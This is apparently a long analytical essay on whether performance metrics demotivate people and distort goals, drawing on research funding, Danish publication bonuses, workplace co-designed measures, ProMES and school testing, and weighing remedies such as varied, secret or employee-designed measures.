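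The paper opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, whose case illustrates the difference. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant but strongly advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, succeeded within four years, and later shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it. The NIH's rules gave Capecchi good reason to play safe, but they had clearly not demotivated him. A more cautious scientist might have followed the advice without caring any less about genetics.

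The study can't isolate the effect of freedom either, because HHMI also gives its scientists more money, time, feedback of better quality and prestige. HHMI scientists did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. A critic on the blog Nintil calls the estimated effect huge and perhaps too good to be true, and doubts that the approach would scale, since HHMI funds a narrow elite. Another weakness is that the study measures success by citations, which are one of the proxies in question. A boring paper by a famous scientist can attract many citations, although the researchers point to separate evidence that the prestige of an HHMI appointment has only a modest effect on them.

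Azoulay and colleagues write that NIH peer review "crowds out" scientific exploration. They mean it steers scientists away from risky work, which is different from a fall in intrinsic motivation. Part of their evidence is that NIH reviewers gave worse scores to applications from HHMI scientists. The reviewers may have disliked the bolder ideas, but generously funded scientists may also put less effort into their applications.

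### What surveys of researchers can establish

One way to learn whether metrics demotivate scientists is to ask how much they enjoy their work, find out separately how their departments measure people, and see whether the two are related. This is safer than asking them directly whether citation counts discourage them, because a scientist who says yes is giving her own theory of why she feels discouraged, and she may be wrong.

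The questions to the Danish shop stewards measure what people think of the bonuses, so any effect on motivation is an inference from the number of articles. Someone could agree that a bonus is a device for management control and still enjoy her research as much as ever. She might approve of the control if she thinks some of her colleagues need managing. She could also agree that department heads use bonuses to show appreciation without feeling any more motivated herself.

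In January 2011, Mouritzen and Opstrup sent a questionnaire to all 4,984 academic employees at the departments they had selected for their project. It covered motivation, incentives, publication strategies, leadership and job situations, so the researchers could compare the answers with what each department did. About 53% of the staff responded.

That is a good response rate for a long questionnaire, but it leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose 60% of respondents said that metrics had reduced their motivation. The figure for everyone who received the questionnaire could be anywhere from 32%, if no non-respondents felt that way, to 79%, if all of them did. Unhappy researchers may be more likely to respond because they have something to complain about, or less likely because they have stopped caring. People who have already left research don't receive the questionnaire, and they may include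 those the system discouraged most.

Even a perfect response rate would not rule out other explanations for researchers' unhappiness. In a survey on research culture published in 2020 by Wellcome, a British research charity, many researchers complained about metrics, but many also complained about fierce competition and insecure careers. A postdoc whose contract ends next year may dread looking at her citation count mainly because she fears losing her job.

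Insecurity and competition can do harm under any measure. If ten people apply for one permanent post, nine will be disappointed, even if the committee reads every paper carefully and chooses the best scientist. In Denmark, young researchers competed for three-year assistant professor posts, and then for permanent ones, long before anyone paid them a bonus for an article. Agents in Braganza's simulations also gave up under strong competition, even though they valued the goal no less than before.

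Metrics may still make competition harder to bear. A scientist with a temporary contract can check her citation count every morning and compare it with those of her rivals, which she couldn't do if a committee read her work once every five years. In that case both explanations would be partly right. Comparing permanent and temporary staff in the same department would help to separate the two explanations, since both groups face similar metrics but have different job security. If permanent staff were just as discouraged, insecurity would be a weaker explanation. But people with permanent jobs have usually done well on the metrics, which alone may make them mind the metrics less.

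### Side projects

In their reply, Braganza and his co-authors say they have noticed in their own work and their students' that side projects "pursued for joy" can be richer, more interesting and more quickly completed than main projects. They contrast these side projects with work done for credit, grants or a degree.

Many scientists will recognise the experience, but it is an anecdote. The reply gives no number of projects and no definition of a side project, and its authors were already critical of proxies. People can also choose side projects that are small or easy, while a main project may include months of dull but necessary work. A scientist may enjoy a side project because it is going well, rather than doing well at it because she enjoys it. She can also drop a failing side project without telling anyone, whereas she usually has to explain a failed main project to a supervisor or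 funder. A fair comparison would have to include all the abandoned side projects.

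## Ways to measure without demotivating

Some of the remedies in the reply by John, Braganza and their colleagues are meant to give ordinary work the freedom of a side project, which nobody scores. The researchers took most of their suggestions from the commentators, who were mainly trying to stop proxies from drifting away from their goals. A remedy for that drift may not improve motivation, and some could reduce it. Most of the suggestions are aimed at improving the proxy or strengthening intrinsic motivation, and few at reducing competition, the third lever in Braganza's model.

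### Reminding people what the measure is for

In their commentary, Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers describe a child watching videos on a tablet. When a parent says it is time to put the tablet down, the child understands what the parent means but puts it down on a table and keeps watching. More detailed instructions wouldn't help much, because each new condition gives a determined child another loophole. Ullman and Bridgers suggest appealing to what both sides already understand, for instance by adding "you know what I mean". A hospital could similarly tell nurses what its check-up target is for, and that nobody should hurry a frightened patient to meet it.

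Reminding staff of the goal costs almost nothing. It is meant to keep the proxy from drifting away from that goal, but it might also protect motivation by treating staff as people who share the hospital's purpose. However, the commentary supports it with everyday examples instead of workplace tests, and the Hanoi case suggests a limit. The residents who farmed rats surely knew that the government wanted fewer of them. A reminder would have left them no excuse of misunderstanding, but they would still have been paid a cent per tail. A nurse whose manager talks about compassion and then ranks her by the number of patients she sees may well become more cynical, because the speech and the ranking contradict each other.

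Sometimes the regulator doesn't share the goal. Robertson and colleagues point out that social media companies treat watch time as a sign of what users want, although people instinctively attend to threatening material whether they want it or not. They propose letting users say what they would like to see. John and colleagues like the idea and imagine a button for rejecting unwanted content, but admit that companies may refuse because it wouldn't make them money.

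### Professional norms in place of incentives

An emergency doctor can replace the hard question of whether a patient is having a heart attack with three simple ones. Burns argues that medical rules of thumb like this often work better than proxies because the hospital and the doctor both want the right diagnosis. If the hospital paid a bonus for every heart attack diagnosed, the same three questions would become a proxy, and doctors would have a reason to read doubtful answers as signs of a heart attack.

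John and colleagues, following Muller, therefore prefer to encourage "peer norms and professionalism" where they can. This should help with both harms, because people who hold themselves to a standard have less reason to look for shortcuts, and a regulator who relies on that standard doesn't imply that they lack one. The best evidence comes from the Pennsylvania heart surgeons and the American project on catheter infections, both described earlier. Somebody still measured the results in both cases, so they are better evidence for measuring without rewards than for trusting people without measuring.

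Norms have other drawbacks. A profession takes years to train people in them, so a ministry can't introduce more of them by next year. They can also protect the wrong people, as they may have done at Bristol, and they offer little help with work that people do only for the money.

### Time that counts towards nothing

The reply also proposes alternating measured work with periods that don't count towards any proxy. A school might teach to a test for part of the term and leave the rest free of assessment. The reply suggests that cutting recess in American schools to make more time for test preparation may be counterproductive.

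Leaving some of people's time unmeasured should limit both proxy failure and demotivation, because a proxy cannot distort work it doesn't cover and people regain some freedom. The evidence from workplaces is indirect. The closest comes from the Howard Hughes appointments, but they differed from ordinary grants in several other ways.

The main difficulty is keeping the time free. Suppose a university gives a postdoc every Friday for whatever interests her. If her next job depends on her publications, she will probably spend Fridays on another paper, even though the university no longer measures what she does on them. The time is free in practice only if later evaluations exclude the results or she is secure enough not to care.

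The drawbacks of giving staff free time also depend on who gets it. A devoted clinician may do their best work in five free hours a week, while an indifferent colleague may do very little. A hospital can identify the indifferent clinician by checking how staff use the time, but then it is measuring the devoted one again too.

### Learning through play

Children at play are perhaps the clearest example of people achieving something valuable without aiming at a measure of it. In his commentary, Robin Samuelsson of Uppsala University argues that they learn as a by-product of doing something they enjoy. Young animals of many species play, even though play looks purposeless. Because play has no fixed external goal, it may prepare them for situations nobody could have planned for, which one group of biologists called "training for the unexpected". The lack of an external goal also means that a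 child building a dam in a stream, for example, has no reason to game a measure.

Samuelsson supports this with a 2022 evaluation by Durkin and colleagues, which followed children from a state pre-kindergarten programme up to the sixth grade. He cites it for the finding that academically oriented programmes don't produce better academic results. He also cites research that tests play directly, including a 2018 study by Toub and colleagues, in which preschool children developed their vocabulary through play after an adult had read a book with them. He uses it as an example of play matching or beating goal-oriented teaching.

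The first study is weaker support than it seems. A programme of early lessons can fail because the lessons were poor or the children too young, and its failure doesn't show that play would have succeeded. The second study is more relevant, but the adults in it did have a goal, which was to teach vocabulary. This kind of guided play is distinctive because the children don't have to pursue the goal themselves. For regulators, this suggests that a measure can be useful while the people being measured concentrate on something else.

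Samuelsson also warns that play can become a target. If schools adopt it to raise easily measured results, they may narrow it until it loses the looseness that made it useful. For example, a ministry might require 45 minutes of guided play a day and send inspectors to check. Nurseries would then have a reason to choose games that look educational to an inspector, and a child who would rather watch a beetle might be called back to join in. The proxy would have drifted from its goal and the child would be enjoying herself less, which are the two harms that play was meant to remedy.

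Some adult jobs leave more room for play than others. An engineer can tinker with a spare machine, but a surgeon can't experiment on a patient out of curiosity.

### Several measures, at once or in turn

Relying on one proxy is risky because everyone can exploit the same thing. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, recommend a varied and changing set instead. They point to the brain, where separate circuits drive eating, drinking and mating, and where getting stuck on a single goal is a mark of addiction. They also imagine a population of programs playing rock-paper-scissors. If all of them always play rock, a program that always plays paper takes over, and then one that always plays scissors replaces it. The population keeps cycling through the same strategies without improving, whereas a varied population forces each program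 to find something new.

A regulator who combines several proxies into one score still has a single proxy, which remains open to proxy failure. Suppose a university gives 5 points for a paper, which takes 60 days, and 1 point for a public talk, which takes 2 days. In 60 days a researcher can earn 5 points by writing a paper or 30 by giving talks. John and colleagues nevertheless expect combining proxies to slow the failure down, because the weaknesses of one proxy may offset those of another.

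To get the full benefit of using several measures, the regulator has to give up a single consistent ranking. A person ranks water above bread when judging by thirst and bread above water when judging by hunger, and doesn't need to merge the two into one score. Similarly, a funder could set up three panels with different criteria and let each award a third of the money, so that no single formula would describe a successful application. John and colleagues cite computer simulations in which agents with several separate objectives learned better than agents with one, particularly when their surroundings kept changing. Simulated agents have no morale, so these results concern only the proxy's drift.

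Changing the proxy over time relies on people needing time to find shortcuts. Suppose a new measure adds 1 to the goal in each of its first two years, then subtracts 1 a year once people have learned to game it. Keeping it for six years yields 2 − 4 = −2, while using three such measures for two years each yields 6. But if the regulator then reuses the same three measures and everybody remembers the shortcuts, the next six years yield −6. The regulator therefore needs a steady supply of new measures. Staff have to learn each one, and a teacher on her fourth set of priorities in eight years may stop taking any of them seriously.

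The reply also suggests giving different teams different proxies, perhaps at random, and keeping the teams somewhat apart so that nobody recombines the proxies into one. Kurth-Nelson and his co-authors cite experiments in which groups did better when members first worked alone and then pooled their solutions. Nurses on neighbouring wards might still resent being judged by different standards, especially if one is easier to meet.

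More measures can also mean more control, which affects motivation, as the earlier algebra shows. In that example, the regulator rewarded only one of two equally valuable kinds of work. Now suppose it measures and rewards both at the same rate of 0.5, and the agent loses motivation in proportion to the sum of the two rates.

| Motivation lost per unit of reward (*c*) | Goal value with one kind of work rewarded | Goal value with both rewarded |
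|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 1.40 |

Without any reward the goal value is 2, and adding the second measure doubles the change the first one made to it, whether that was a gain or a loss. Measuring both tasks works well against diverted effort, since neither goes unrewarded, but it makes severe demotivation worse, though easier to see. When *c* is 0.8 and only one kind of work counts, the proxy improves while the goal suffers, but when both count, effort on each falls from 1 to 0.7 and the regulator can tell that something is wrong.

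The result would be different if people minded only the fact of being measured. With a fixed loss of motivation of 0.3, the goal value is 1.90 when one kind of work is rewarded and 2.40 when both are. Once the regulator measures one kind, measuring the other causes no further loss of motivation, so the regulator might as well measure both.

### Criteria that nobody can read in advance

Haig would make proxies less visible so that they are harder to game. Haig suggests that clear criteria encourage people to do only what the criteria require, and that people may strive more for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work. For example, a company learns whether customers wanted its product only after making it, and a connoisseur may not know what she is looking for until she sees it.

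Haig distinguishes between using a measure to encourage good work before an evaluation and using it to predict good work afterward. A bonus is meant to encourage, so employees need to know the general goal, but detailed guidance on the proxies may undermine the bonus's purpose. Keeping the proxies secret keeps employees' effort spread over the whole job. A job interview is meant to predict, and a weaker candidate may win by giving a better impression of the qualities the panel wants. Secrecy helps here by leaving candidates unsure which qualities to fake.

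These are arguments and illustrations rather than trials, and they deal mainly with drift. A vague criterion could raise or lower motivation. An ambitious designer may enjoy a brief that says only "make it good", while a junior doctor whose promotion depends on unstated standards may worry about what they are. If she is passed over, she can't tell whether her work was weak or her manager prefers his friends. If Fernández-Dols is right that people cheat when instructions seem arbitrary, a vague criterion might even encourage the gaming it was supposed to prevent.

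Secrecy also works only for a while. After two or three rounds of promotions, staff will look at who was promoted and infer the criteria, perhaps wrongly.

A lottery might avoid some of this. A hospital could publish a list of ten things it cares about and announce that it will examine two of them, chosen at random at the end of the year. Staff wouldn't know which two to concentrate on, and nobody could accuse the manager of picking them to suit a favourite. But the hospital would need to be able to measure all ten, and a clinician who did badly only on the two chosen would have reason to feel unlucky.

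### Research assessment with fewer numbers

Universities and funders are trying a related approach, which is to rely more on judgement than on counts. In 2022, European research organisations drew up the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, and the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment brings together its signatories. They commit to judging research mainly by qualitative peer review, with numbers in a supporting role, and to abandoning inappropriate uses of the journal impact factor.

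The narrative CV applies the same idea to individuals. A scientist describes what she has contributed instead of giving a long list of publications. The Royal Society's Résumé for Researchers, for example, has sections for contributions to knowledge, the development of other people, the research community and society.

This should reduce the proxy's drift, because splitting one study into three papers doesn't make a better story. It might also help motivation by giving credit for work that people value and counts leave out, such as training a student well. But Haig's point about interviews applies here too. A narrative rewards whoever writes the most persuasive account, which may favour confident people and native speakers. A narrative also brings more of a scientist's life under assessment. Someone who used to help a struggling student because she wanted to may start to see that help as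 material for her next application.

Reading also takes time. If four panel members each spend 20 minutes on each of 100 CVs, they spend about 133 hours in total, whereas a clerk can sort the same applicants by citation count in an afternoon. Tired panel members may look up the citation counts anyway.

A funder could test such a reform by randomly assigning applicants to submit either a narrative or a conventional CV. It could then compare the later work of those selected under each format, and survey all the applicants over several years about how they feel about their research. The number of institutions that have signed an agreement, or of applicants who like the new form, is little evidence of whether the reform reduces proxy failure or demotivation.

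### Measures that employees help design

Researchers have tested co-designed measures in workplaces more thoroughly than most other remedies. For *Why do employees take more initiatives to improve their performance* (2012), Groen, Wouters and Wilderom spent a year at a beverage company helping its bottling-line maintenance technicians develop measures of their own results. Employees in such a project can influence a measure's name, purpose, formula, data source and target, but managers still set priorities and deadlines.

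Co-design could address both harms. Technicians know the machines, so they can spot a misleading figure that a manager would accept. They are also less likely to take a measure as an accusation if they wrote it themselves.

Groen and her co-authors studied why people who help design measures also show more initiative, meaning that they start improvements unprompted and persist with them. They drew on 156 meetings, 34 interviews, questionnaires and the company's performance data. The technicians came to view taking initiative more favourably, and felt more capable of it and under more social pressure to do it. The department's performance improved once it began using the measures.

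The study covers one company, where the researchers took part in the project, so some of the improvement may have come from their attention. Being answerable to colleagues may also be easier to accept than being answerable to head office, but it is still social pressure. In the two British medical practices that McDonald and her colleagues compared, there was more discontent in the one where doctors checked one another more closely.

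The company did not use the measures for formal appraisals or rewards. *Devising performance agreements together improves work* (2012), a summary of Groen's research from the University of Twente, reports that performance still improved considerably and that employees said the indicators let them show how well they did their work. Groen found that performance was linked to discussions and compliments, but not to rewards such as bonuses and promotion. This fits the laboratory finding that praise raises motivation and payment often doesn't. However, the link with compliments may exist because managers compliment people who are already doing well.

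Groen's dissertation, *Enabling employees through co-development of performance measures* (2012), likewise suggests that managers get better results from using good measures to evaluate people than from attaching explicit rewards to those measures. This may help explain an inconsistency in earlier research. *Employee participation in developing performance measures and job performance* (2013) notes that some studies find no direct benefit from participation, and proposes that different uses of the measures as incentives cancel each other out. For example, a company could gain goodwill by letting staff design a measure, then lose it by tying their pay to the result.

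*High Job Performance Through Co-Developing Performance Measures With Employees* (Groen, Wilderom and Wouters, 2017), a later survey of 95 employees and 88 of their managers, found that employees who took part in developing their measures tended to perform better. The link was mediated by how good people thought the measures were and how much control employees felt over performing well. Because this was a survey, the influence could also run the other way, since managers may have invited their best employees to help.

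The Productivity Measurement and Enhancement System (ProMES) is an older method with a longer record. Members of a unit define their objectives, choose indicators for each, and draw a curve showing how much each level of performance is worth to the organisation. A maintenance team might decide that cutting stoppages from ten hours a month to five is worth 50 points, but cutting them from five to zero is worth only 10. The team can see from the flatter part of the curve when to turn to something else, which an ordinary target doesn't show.

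A meta-analysis of 83 field studies, *The Productivity Measurement And Enhancement System*, found large improvements in productivity in many types of workplace, some of which lasted for years. A dissertation, *Identifying the factors that contribute to the effectiveness of the Productivity Measurement* (2003), also reports very positive results but finds that they vary greatly. The gains may include some closed proxy failure, to the extent that they come from the indicators the staff chose and then pursued. ProMES also combines participation with feedback and clearer objectives, so its success doesn't show that participation caused the gains.

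Co-design takes a lot of time and produces measures that suit one place. *Employee participation, performance metrics, and job performance* (2017) points out that an operational measure needs the right degree of context to mean anything to the people who use it. But a measure that makes sense to one team of bottling technicians may be useless for comparing that team with another. A ministry can't decide which of 500 schools needs help if each school has designed its own measure. Indifferent employees might also use their influence to choose a target they have already met.

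### Keeping plain measures for basic standards

That need for comparison is one reason to keep some plain tests. John and colleagues themselves say that abandoning educational proxies would probably be counterproductive where children have to meet basic standards of literacy and numeracy.

A simple measure works better for reading than for most goals. If a test asks a nine-year-old to read an unfamiliar passage and explain it, the easiest way to prepare her is largely to teach her to read, so her score has little room to diverge from her ability. Missing a problem also does serious harm, because a child who can't read will struggle with every other subject. Unless someone checks, a devoted teacher may overlook a quiet pupil who has learned to guess from the pictures. The Rwandan experiment suggests that even tying teachers' pay to pupils' learning can increase that learning.

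A school can test children without much insult to their teachers if it uses the results only to decide who gets extra lessons, because it is then assessing the children's needs rather than the teachers' motives. A pass mark also puts less pressure on people than a ranking, since every class can reach it and there is no reward for going further.

However, pass marks can skew how a teacher divides her attention. In a class of 30, perhaps 20 pupils will pass whatever happens, six are close to the line and four are far below it. If the school judges the teacher by how many pass, she has good reason to concentrate on the six and neglect the four who need her most. Recording each child's progress would make the four count again to some extent, but it would also complicate the measure and give the teacher one more figure to worry about.
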